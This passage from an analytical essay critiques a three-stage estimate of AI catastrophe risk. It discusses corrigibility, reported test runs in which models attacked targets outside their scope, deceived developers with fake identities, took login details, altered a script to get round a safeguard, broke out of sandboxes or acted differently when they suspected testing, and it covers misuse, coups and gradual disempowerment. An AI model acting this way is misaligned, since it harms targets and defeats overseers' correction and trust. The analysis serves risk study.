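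The result also depends on people never correcting the goal. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person who can keep changing the goal can make steady gains by naming the attributes that matter most at each moment. This requires a robot that wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and doesn't interfere with changes to its goal. If the robot can waste resources, only switching it off immediately rules out a loss in the worst case. An AI with slightly wrong values that accepts correction may therefore be much safer than one with better values that resists it, and a single scale from well to badly aligned leaves out this difference.

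Grace also doubts that useful AI has to optimise so relentlessly. An ordinary thermostat pursues a temperature in a very limited way, but one could imagine a version that builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Most customers would want something much closer to the ordinary thermostat. If extreme optimisation has harmful side effects, companies have a reason to avoid it, although she notes that they will care less about harm to other people. This is some reason to expect partly aligned systems to be less dangerous than the theorems imply, but not to lower the 5% in the table to zero.

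### Misaligned enough for catastrophe

One reply is to keep the three stages but define "misaligned" as "misaligned enough for catastrophe". The middle stage is then a yes-or-no question again, and harmless faults no longer count.

Whether an AI is misaligned enough to cause a catastrophe depends on much more than the AI. A model that tries to copy itself to other computers might be misaligned enough if nobody is watching its network traffic, but not if a competent security team is. To estimate the probability for the misalignment stage, a forecaster would first have to predict the AI's abilities, the safeguards around it and how governments would respond, all of which the catastrophe stage was supposed to cover.

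Taken literally, the definition makes the catastrophe stage redundant. If "enough" means that catastrophe will follow, the third factor is 100%, and in the worked example the second factor has to be 8.05%. The total is right only because the forecaster has already accounted for the chance of catastrophe in the second stage. This also hides disagreement. Suppose one person thinks there is an 80% chance of badly aligned AI, which people would stop nine times out of ten. Another thinks there is a 10% chance of it, and that it would cause a catastrophe eight times out of ten. Ignoring better-aligned systems, both would report 8% for misalignment and 100% for catastrophe, even though the first person should want to protect the institutions that would stop the AI and the second should worry about how weak they are.

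A looser version takes "enough" to mean that catastrophe is more likely than not. This leads back to the product for badly aligned systems, 10% times 60%, which again leaves out two percentage points of risk. A threshold works better if it describes the system's own behaviour, for example that it would resist being switched off in more than one situation in 1,000. Forecasters could then estimate how often AI crosses that line without first predicting how the world would respond. They would still have to add the risk from systems below the line, which makes the calculation a sum over two degrees of misalignment.

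### Rates of misbehaviour in current systems

Researchers who test AI systems already report misalignment as rates. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before its release. Some of the model's runs included a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed such an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5.

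Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local parts of the environment, the model still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks were switched off throughout, so the 29.2% describes the model's tendencies, not what the public product would do.

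It isn't always clear that these were failures of alignment in Carlsmith's sense, which requires a fault in the system's objectives and not just a mistake. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. Some of these cases may have been honest misunderstandings, but in others Astra had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that Astra sometimes recognised that an action was out of scope and went ahead because it considered the action harmless or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. Misunderstanding doesn't explain those cases well. Astra was better than the two older models in one respect, since they never asked for permission at all, but it attacked more often.

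OpenAI's own tests, which graded misbehaviour in simulated tasks by severity, ranked the models the other way round. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra received 34 flags at severity three or higher in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, against 73 for Sol. However, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for login details. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a service's login details and used them to read Slack messages. In another, it altered a script to get round a safeguard.

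Astra was more than four times as likely as Sol to misbehave in AISI's tests and less than half as likely in the other set. Both results can be right, because practical alignment depends on the situation. If both models did the same 54,218 tasks, and a severe flag counted the same as a completed attack, Astra would misbehave more often overall if more than about one task in 320 resembled AISI's tests. The two kinds of failure are not really equivalent, but the calculation illustrates how a small share of unusual situations can reverse the ranking.

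Rates also depend on what one counts. In July 2026, AISI found that agents had taken unrequested actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity challenge. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, and that the agents targeted real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) counts 19 actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers traced all 19 to "a few connected behaviors", so treating them as 19 independent pieces of evidence would overstate the evidence. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. Ordinary users would probably see a lower rate.

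OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows a company turning grades like these into a yes-or-no judgement. According to Mint, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It would also push ahead without permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. But it had improved on "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said there was a trade-off between the two and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Because that bar was for releasing a product, a model can fall below it and still belong among the partly aligned systems that have only a small chance of causing a catastrophe. Passing doesn't rule out danger either, since a model's worst behaviour could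 be rare or appear only outside tests.

Rare behaviour is difficult to rule out by testing. A model that misbehaves in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without misbehaving, and one that misbehaves in 0.3% has the same chance of completing 1,000. GPT-5.5's measured rate of zero came from fewer tests than the newer models' rates, so its true rate might not be zero. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. The post *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next* more bluntly dismisses broad claims about alignment based on rates from "mundane use case tests".

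More tests would narrow the range only if the models behaved the same way in tests as elsewhere. AISI considers this the main limitation of its September results, since Astra may have acted differently when it detected signs of a simulation. A model might attack more freely if nobody seems to be at risk, or less freely if somebody seems to be watching. AISI concluded from the transcripts and earlier incidents that Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

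These rates don't give the chance of catastrophe from a more capable system, even if its aims are no worse. The harm a system can do depends on its abilities, and those are changing quickly. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the new model broke in on all 12 attempts, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had never managed it. If GPT-6.2 Astra made unrequested attacks at Sol's rate of 6.3%, it would be more dangerous than Sol. In a theoretical model by Marklund and colleagues, an AI with an imperfect goal can be useful while its capabilities are limited, but the same goal leads to catastrophe once they are great enough.

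In the sum over degrees, the 5% and the 60% must therefore be averages over the capability levels AI might reach. Current tests cover only the lowest of those levels, and more capable systems could also fail in new ways. AISI based its September tests partly on earlier incidents, and says that spotting failures no previous model has shown is still an open technical problem.

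## Catastrophe through human misuse of obedient AI

Even for well-aligned AI, the table of degrees included a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, partly because people can misuse AI that works as intended. The AI does what its user wants, and the harm comes from the user's aims or from a conflict between users. For example, two governments might each order their AI systems to win a war, and the obedient systems might destroy most of both countries. Catastrophe happens in such futures even though the misalignment stage is false, at least in the narrow sense of "misalignment".

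In the opening example of 1,000 futures, misuse led to catastrophe in 5% of the 480 futures with capable, obedient AI, which added 2.4 percentage points to the risk. Misuse accounts for a larger share of the risk as alignment improves. If research cut the misalignment stage from 40% to 10%, the three-stage product would fall by three quarters, from 9.6% to 2.4%. But the risk from misuse would rise from 2.4% to 3.6%, because more futures would contain obedient AI for people to misuse. The combined risk would fall by only half, from 12% to 6%.

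A model can become better behaved and more useful to an attacker at the same time. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said the newer model also roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding security flaws. Mozilla repairs the flaws, but somebody else could exploit them. The improvement in behaviour may be smaller than it looks, since Mythos 5.2 suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did.

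### Attacks with AI help

To carry out a mass-casualty attack with AI help, someone has to want to kill many people, get access to a system that will assist, learn from it what they couldn't otherwise have learned, do the physical work, and get past any defences. The main worry is that AI could give the necessary skill to people without years of training. Suppose one person in ten million would carry out such an attack if they could. If 30,000 people have the skill, the expected number of attackers is 0.003. If AI extends the skill to 30 million people, the expected number rises to three, even though the proportion of people willing to attack hasn't changed.

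Some people may already have attempted such misuse. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models "could support biological weapons development". This wording doesn't establish what the scientists intended.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether AI can substitute for training. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks resembling steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Roughly half, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The others had only the internet.

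Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells (69% against 55%), but none of these differences was statistically significant. People in the AI group also tended to get further before they stopped. A later analysis pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

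So few people finished that, even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the benefit. Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it, so they overestimated both how easy the work was and how much AI would help.

The trial left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the steps into one project, all of which an attacker would have to do. But it used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The trial is weak evidence about novices using late-2026 models, and it didn't test how much AI can help a team of experts.

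Anthropic has a separate threshold for each of these groups. According to *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 (CB stands for "chemical and biological") if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Most of the trial's participants had backgrounds close to this. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. MCNAIR's outside review of the evidence on Mythos 5.1 describes it as the risk that a well-resourced team could use AI in place of the extremely specialised expertise such a weapon requires.

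Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5, released in June 2026, did not have CB-2 capabilities, but called this conclusion much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and its Transparency Hub lists the later Sonnet 5.5 at CB-1 too.

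The tests for Mythos 5.2 show why a yes-or-no answer is difficult. Anthropic, in extracts quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes an exercise in which teams worked on scientific problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging whether an idea was new. Mowshowitz agrees that the model fell short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have met that threshold.

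Anthropic has also reworded its CB-2 threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that an earlier version described help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", whereas the new one requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new wording seems to set a higher bar, so a model that falls short of it might have met the old one.

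Neither threshold is about extinction. A weapon can do catastrophic damage while killing a tiny fraction of humanity, so a forecaster who learns that a model has reached CB-1 should raise the probability of a catastrophic attack much more than the probability of one that kills everyone.

### Whether an attack could kill everyone

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied the catastrophe step in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and two colleagues tried to disprove their hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether AI could kill every human, not whether it would try to or whether it could cause civilisation to collapse.

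They examined three methods:

- **Nuclear war.** They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with the world's 12,000 or so warheads. The explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.
- **Engineered disease.** They couldn't rule it out. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. An attacker would therefore have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.
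- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** They judged that industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide could make the Earth uninhabitable, which might disprove their hypothesis. But according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), they thought it unclear how AI would be instrumental in this.

They also concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed: the aim of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. None of the scenarios could happen by accident.

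An obedient system could get the required aim from its user, so the requirement doesn't limit this study to misaligned AI. The user would have to want everybody dead, usually including themselves, which few murderers or governments do. The system would also have to keep obeying after the user and the people who kept its power stations running had died.

RAND tested what is possible and did not estimate a probability. Its study covered only three of the possible methods, and The Sociable quotes its warning that an attacker might combine several, or that a shrunken population might not survive the next natural disaster.

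Existential Risk Observatory objects that killing people is easy for anyone who already controls them. Past genocides needed only simple technology, and an AI that had taken control permanently would not need to kill quickly. The same is true of a human ruler with an obedient AI, so the difficulty of a surprise attack is less reassuring if someone can seize power first.

### Seizing power without needing people

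Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out how that could happen in their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. The mechanism works roughly as follows:

1. A leader who wants to seize power illegally needs the help of soldiers, police, officials and engineers. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails.
2. AI becomes able to do their jobs, and institutions replace them because it is cheaper or faster.
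3. A small group controls this workforce. Its members may command it openly, may have secretly built in a loyalty to themselves, or may be the only people with access to the most capable systems.
4. They order it to take over, and it obeys.
5. The same systems then watch the population and run the economy, so the new rulers don't need public cooperation to stay in power.

AI could help a plot stay secret without replacing everyone involved. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If AI reduces the number of people needed to 50, that chance rises to 61%. Real conspirators influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why ordinary dissent protects a country even when most people would go along.

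Such a plot could still fail, because rival groups might have their own AI, robots may be slow to replace soldiers, and developers can train systems to refuse illegal orders. The argument is also more speculative than the one about weapons. Its evidence is that past coups needed people's cooperation, and no trial can measure how a country would fare if coups no longer did. But it assumes a more common motive, since many people have wanted absolute power and hardly any have wanted human extinction.

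A coup would rarely kill everyone. Whether it counts as disempowerment depends partly on its reach and duration. A dictatorship that takes over one country and collapses 20 years later is a lesser disaster. To disempower humanity, the group would have to extend its rule to the whole world, perhaps through the economic and military lead its AI provides, and make that rule permanent. It seems more sensible to say that humanity has lost control if nearly everyone has lost it for good than to say that humanity is still in control because the rulers are human. Such a regime could certainly destroy humanity's long-term potential.

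In the table below, misuse of obedient AI does serious harm in 60 of 1,000 futures. The numbers are invented.

| Result of misuse | Futures | Extinction? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack kills millions and society recovers | 30 | No | No |
| An attack kills everyone | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| A coup succeeds in one country and later ends | 15 | No | No |
| A small group permanently rules the world and ruins its future | 14 | No | Yes |

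A forecaster should give the misuse route a probability of 0.1% when estimating extinction, 1.5% when estimating existential catastrophe, and 6% when estimating any disaster on this scale. The final factor of the three-stage product has to refer to the same outcome as the misuse figure, or the two parts of the estimate won't be comparable.

### Does the calculation have to cover misuse?

Defenders of the three-stage calculation can reply that it was meant to cover only misalignment, and Carlsmith says that his estimate excludes misuse. This fully answers the objection if the result is labelled "risk from misaligned AI", but not if it is labelled "extinction risk from AI", because extinction by an engineered plague would count even if the AI was following orders.

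Leaving out misuse can omit much of the risk, even in the estimates of someone who isn't very worried about misalignment. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6% and the risk from misuse at about 8%. If those are separate possibilities, a calculation that covers only misalignment leaves out about three quarters of the risk he sees.

Defenders can also argue that, for extinction alone, leaving out misuse hardly matters because deliberately killing everyone is so difficult. Someone whose three stages multiply to 10% can reasonably ignore a 0.1% chance of extinction through misuse. But the superforecasters' medians multiply to only 0.2%, so adding 0.1% would raise the risk by half.

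Extinction is also hard for a misaligned AI to cause, because RAND's isolated survivors are as hard to reach for an AI pursuing its own ends as for one obeying a terrorist. If this obstacle cut the chance of success to a tenth in both cases, misuse would keep its share of the total. A forecaster who dismisses misuse but keeps a high figure for the catastrophe stage therefore needs to point to a difference between the two cases. A misaligned AI could plausibly want people out of its way and not need them to survive, whereas a human attacker almost always needs them. These differences support a small figure for extinction through misuse, but not for coups, whose leaders intend to live and have much more to gain.

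### Safeguards and mixed cases

Some futures are hard to classify as either misuse or misalignment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes one model released in two forms. Mythos 5.1 has fewer restrictions, and Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Their successors follow the same pattern. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request in either field, an older Claude model answers, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos. The help an attacker could get from the underlying model therefore depends on filters, identity checks and security against theft, which can fail without any change in the model.

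Safeguards have failed before. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports an 11-month gap in Anthropic's safeguards, which led the company to downgrade a verdict it had reached in February. Contractors are unlikely to carry out attacks, so the gap may have done no harm. Another worry, which the Russian-language report *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026) attributes to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, is that someone could train another system on a model's answers and reproduce its dangerous abilities without its restrictions.

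If an attacker gets past the filters, the AI does what its user wants and what its designer tried to prevent. It is aligned with the user's intentions but may be misaligned with the designer's, depending on whether the fault lies in the system's objectives or only in the filter. A secret loyalty raises the same problem, since the system serves whoever planted the loyalty and works against the government that bought the system. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) classifies "deliberately engineered misalignment" as misalignment, though a forecaster interested in coups might as reasonably call it misuse. Either classification works if the forecaster chooses it before estimating the probability of each stage and counts each future once.

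A coup can also turn into a takeover by the AI. Someone who replaces an army with AI has to trust it with the army's weapons, and removes the people who might have noticed that it was disloyal. The three-stage product includes the resulting catastrophe if the AI keeps the power for itself, but omits it if the AI hands the power over as ordered.

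## Gradual disempowerment without a takeover

In a coup or an AI takeover, somebody or something tries to seize power. Humanity might also lose control without any such attempt, if people and institutions hand one task after another to AI because it does the work better or more cheaply. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out how this could happen:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
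2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI supplies the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
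5. Losing influence over one system makes it harder to keep influence over the others.
6. Humanity could end up permanently unable to command resources or affect what happens to it.

The influence people have simply because they are needed is easy to overlook, since no society has ever done without it.

Suppose a state relies on its citizens as soldiers and gets 70 of every 100 units of its revenue from taxing wages and what workers buy. If half the workforce goes on strike for a year, revenue falls by 35%, so the government has a strong reason to negotiate. Now suppose AI does nearly all the work, and taxes on AI companies have doubled total revenue to 200 units, of which only 4 come from workers. The same strike reduces revenue by 1%. The government also has less financial reason to pay for schools and hospitals. To break up a protest, it no longer needs police and soldiers who might refuse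 because they have relatives in the crowd. All of this could happen without anyone planning it, through a finance ministry taxing the most profitable companies and an army buying equipment that keeps its soldiers out of danger.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to rentier states, which rely on income from resources such as oil and are often less accountable to their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but resource income doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and remains one. However, Norway still needs its citizens to work, govern and fight, so its example may not apply to a state that can use AI for those jobs.

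Citizens of the automated state could still vote, but their politicians might rely on AI to recommend and draft laws and to explain existing ones. Voters who got most of their news and entertainment from AI might come to see human decisions as slow and risky. A government that didn't need its citizens might also do less to protect their savings or redistribute income, leaving them less money to influence markets, the media and the next election.

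Paul Christiano described an earlier version of this decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that AI will make people much better at pursuing goals they can measure, such as reducing reported crime, than goals they can't, such as reducing actual crime. At first people can correct the worst results by choosing better measures. Eventually the systems become too complicated, and too good at producing favourable measurements, for people to steer them. In Christiano's version the AI pursues the wrong thing, so the misalignment stage arguably still applies. Kulveit and colleagues focus more on institutions, which might drift away from human interests even if every AI did what its developer wanted.

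### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh separates two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is that an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The disruptions in her main scenario include manipulation by AI assistants, security breaches, surveillance, loss of trust and economic upheaval.

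The trigger for a collapse can be modest and need not involve AI. Suppose a serious shock, such as a financial crash or an epidemic, has a 10% chance of happening each year. If a resilient society has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing after each shock, the chance of a collapse within 50 years is about 0.5%. If AI has weakened society so much that the chance of collapse after each shock is 1 in 10, the 50-year chance rises to about 39%, even though shocks are no more frequent. A forecaster who looked only for disasters that AI sets off would miss nearly all of this increase.

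Kasirzadeh's account and the one by Kulveit and colleagues both describe gradual change, but in hers institutions become fragile and break. In the other, institutions may work better than ever while serving people less and less, and no trigger is necessary. That account also requires very capable AI, because AI replaces people throughout the economy and the state. Many of the harms on Kasirzadeh's list already occur on a smaller scale, so her route could be open even if AI never reaches the level the capability stage requires.

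Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment are easy to confuse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, defines "gradual loss of control" much as Kasirzadeh defines accumulative risk, with a critical event at the end. But it illustrates the term with a scenario of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford to live. Forecasters estimating both risks should treat them separately, because a policy that made society more resilient to shocks might do nothing to keep people influential.

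### Whether this route bypasses misalignment

If "aligned" means that an AI does what its user wants, gradual disempowerment can happen without misalignment. In the example of the automated state, every system does its job as instructed. Splitting the risk into capability, misalignment and catastrophe leaves out such futures.

If "aligned" means that society as a whole serves human values, the same futures count as misaligned, but the misalignment stage then nearly restates the outcome. If 48 of the 480 futures with capable, obedient AI end in gradual disempowerment, the society-wide definition moves all 48 into the misalignment stage. Catastrophe then follows in all of them, because they count as misaligned only because people permanently lost influence. Estimating how many futures to move therefore already requires estimating the risk from gradual disempowerment.

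The word "user" is also a problem, because many AI systems will work for companies and ministries. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, one of the paper's co-authors argued that AI aligned with such institutions would probably disempower people, because institutions serve people much less reliably than they seem to. A ministry's AI might protect the ministry's budget and procedures even if most of its officials would rather change them. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who disputed the paper's conclusion, agreed that aligning every AI with an organisation's mission would be dangerous. But he claimed the problem would not be existential if AI could reliably serve the intentions of individual people at little extra cost.

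Tom Davidson's report on coups described people seizing power with obedient AI. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), he thinks the convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people in charge of everyone else. In the version he considers most distinctive, AI doesn't seek power but persistently falls somewhat short of serving its users. Such AI is partly aligned, but a yes-or-no misalignment stage has to count it as either aligned or misaligned.

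Davidson doubts that AI would stay partly aligned for long. Millions of AI researchers, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person, could spend years working on alignment while people were slowly losing influence. If they were aligned well enough to make some progress, they could build on it, and if they were deliberately sabotaging the work instead, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. He allows that alignment might also get harder as AI becomes more capable and its work more complicated. Partial alignment might then last long enough for this version of gradual disempowerment to happen, though he isn't convinced this is plausible.

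### Would aligned assistants warn us?

Greenblatt expects that if AI reliably follows individual people's intentions, people will ask it where their society is heading. If it told a company's shareholders that a new way of running the company would leave them powerless, they would choose a different one. Shareholders, board members and officials all want to keep their own power, so at least some people should succeed in keeping it, even if they aren't public-spirited and don't cooperate with anyone.

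Davidson makes a similar argument about money. If AI ends wages, all income goes to the owners of machines and companies, who by default are human. They can have AI invest for them, and governments can tax any income that AI systems earn for themselves. What people buy would still influence culture, even if AI produced most of it.

Owning something doesn't guarantee lasting influence, though. Suppose a family's investments grow by 5% a year in an economy that grows by 15%. After 30 years the family is more than four times as rich, but its share of the world's wealth has fallen by over 90%. Property rights also depend on the state's willingness to enforce them, and the state may by then have little need of the family. But if other people own the faster-growing investments, power has passed to them and not to AI. This supports Davidson's view that the economic argument points towards extreme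 inequality more than towards everyone's disempowerment.

The main answer to the critics is that a warning doesn't remove the pressure to compete. Suppose two companies decide each year whether to keep people in charge or hand all decisions to AI. Each gains 3 if both keep people in charge, and 1 if both hand over. If only one hands over, it gains 5 and its rival gains nothing. In a single year, each company does better by handing over, whatever its rival does, and a truthful AI assistant would have to tell it so. A co-author of the paper told Greenblatt that if coordinating is expensive, people might walk into such a trap "with eyes wide open".

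Davidson replies that the contest will repeat, which can make cooperation stable. Suppose each company keeps people in charge until the other breaks the deal, then hands control to AI permanently. Let d be the chance each year that the contest continues for another. A company that keeps the deal can expect a total of 3/(1 − d), while one that breaks it can expect 5 + d/(1 − d). Keeping the deal is at least as good when d is 50% or higher. Cooperation fails if one company has a good chance of winning outright within a year, or if neither can tell whether the other has cheated. Davidson himself raises the second difficulty, noting that one country's AI may be unable to check that another country's AI will keep its promises without inspecting how it was trained, which the other country may refuse to allow.

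The number of parties that have to agree also matters. Davidson points out that only dozens of people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. But in trying to make the best case for the opposing view, he imagines about 20 frontier companies and several rival groups of countries. If each party has an independent 90% chance of accepting good advice, the chance that all of them accept it is 59% with five parties and 12% with 20. In practice, the chances would probably not be independent, since parties that consult the same few AI models would tend to be right or wrong together.

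People may also not want the advice. A participant in the LessWrong discussion proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that an AI that satisfies people's preferences won't make them wiser. Someone who doesn't want to question a cherished belief can have an obedient assistant that leaves it alone. Another participant, borrowing an argument from Christiano, replied that people who did listen would keep their influence, so if only 1% listened, human control over the future might shrink a hundredfold but wouldn't vanish. The first participant answered that some problems can be solved only if nearly everyone acts sensibly. For example, a race would continue if half of the decision-makers let their assistants negotiate a treaty to end it and the other half refused to take part.

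Others in the discussion thought that leaders who paused to consult people would lose to rivals who didn't. Greenblatt said this misread him, because AI could run an organisation from day to day and still tell its owners whether they were losing control of it. This seems right, and if AI serves individuals faithfully, it is hard to explain how everyone could be disempowered. But the argument is much less reassuring for people who own little and hold no office. Davidson accepts that competition could leave a small elite in control without anyone having plotted a coup. If that elite ruled permanently and ruined the future, it would be an existential catastrophe that neither the misalignment stage nor an estimate of the risk from coups would cover.

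Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity* that the public would fight back long before a catastrophe. He criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for describing only the feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, their scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas people usually organise against a technology they see as a threat. They respond to their own interpretation of events, as when customers who believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

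Davidson similarly expects a slow danger to be easier to understand and resist as it develops. But opposition works best while a government still needs its opponents, and in the automated state, strikes had lost most of their power before anyone called one. Jedlička thinks some of the worst disruption could come from conflict over AI systems that people expect but nobody has built yet, and he doesn't claim that resistance would make the future safe.

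### From lost influence to extinction

Kulveit and colleagues mainly warn of disempowerment, which they consider an existential catastrophe in itself. This is why the conference version of their paper is titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction too, since people without resources or influence may be unable to keep themselves alive. Kasirzadeh warns of an irreversible collapse, which some people might survive.

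Others think disempowerment could end in extinction. *Gradual disempowerment*, an article by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats this as possible even if people prevent AI from seeking power. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks humans would be unlikely to survive disempowerment for long. Andrew Critch, in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), gives the most detailed route. He expects companies to automate one industry after another until machines can sustain an economy without people. Pollution, resource depletion or war, or all three, would then kill everyone. He expects this to go ahead because a significant and increasingly powerful fraction of people would be willing to accept human extinction.

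Disempowerment is far from certain to lead to extinction, because keeping people alive would be cheap. World output is now roughly $110 trillion a year. In an economy 100 times as large, feeding everybody at $2 a day would take about 0.05% of output. A tiny remaining influence might be enough to secure that, and Greenblatt expects people to survive even if industry destroys most of the natural world. Someone with influence would still have to want people to survive, and they would need breathable air as well as food. Davidson finds extinction much harder to believe than a wasted future, because people who can see that they are going to die have a strong reason to cooperate. He can imagine it only after ideologies that welcome humanity's replacement by AI, or that deny the danger, have spread for many decades.

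RAND researchers concluded that none of the extinction scenarios they studied could happen by accident. Critch's route is a partial exception because nobody has to intend to kill everyone, as long as nobody powerful enough to stop the machines' industry tries to stop it. It also avoids one obstacle the researchers found, since pollution of the whole atmosphere would reach isolated communities that an engineered disease might miss.

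### Published probabilities

Critch estimates a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first AI systems with general human-level abilities and dies out as a result. He adds a separate 50% for extinction after people gradually cede control to such systems, for a total of 85% by 2050. The two events are mutually exclusive, so the 50% is a share of all futures, and the estimates imply about a 77% chance of extinction if humanity escapes the first danger. He places most of the 50% in the 2030s, by which he means that extinction would become inevitable then, even if the last people died in the 2040s.

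These figures are Critch's personal judgement. Adding his whole 50% to a three-stage product would be a mistake. He separates the two dangers by how humanity loses control, not by whether the AI does what its users want, so some of the 50% may involve AI that the misalignment stage already covers.

A participant in the LessWrong discussion gave a probability of about 40%, also without a calculation, but for a much broader outcome that includes extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, with technical alignment solved, is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Somebody who gives those dangers a 20% chance would therefore give disempowerment 2%. Critch's 50% is 25 times as high, although extinction is a narrower outcome than disempowerment. Part of the gap could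 exist because Davidson assumes that alignment has been solved and Critch doesn't. Davidson also expects those in power to protect themselves once they understand the danger, while Critch expects many of them not to mind.

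## Other ways to structure the estimate

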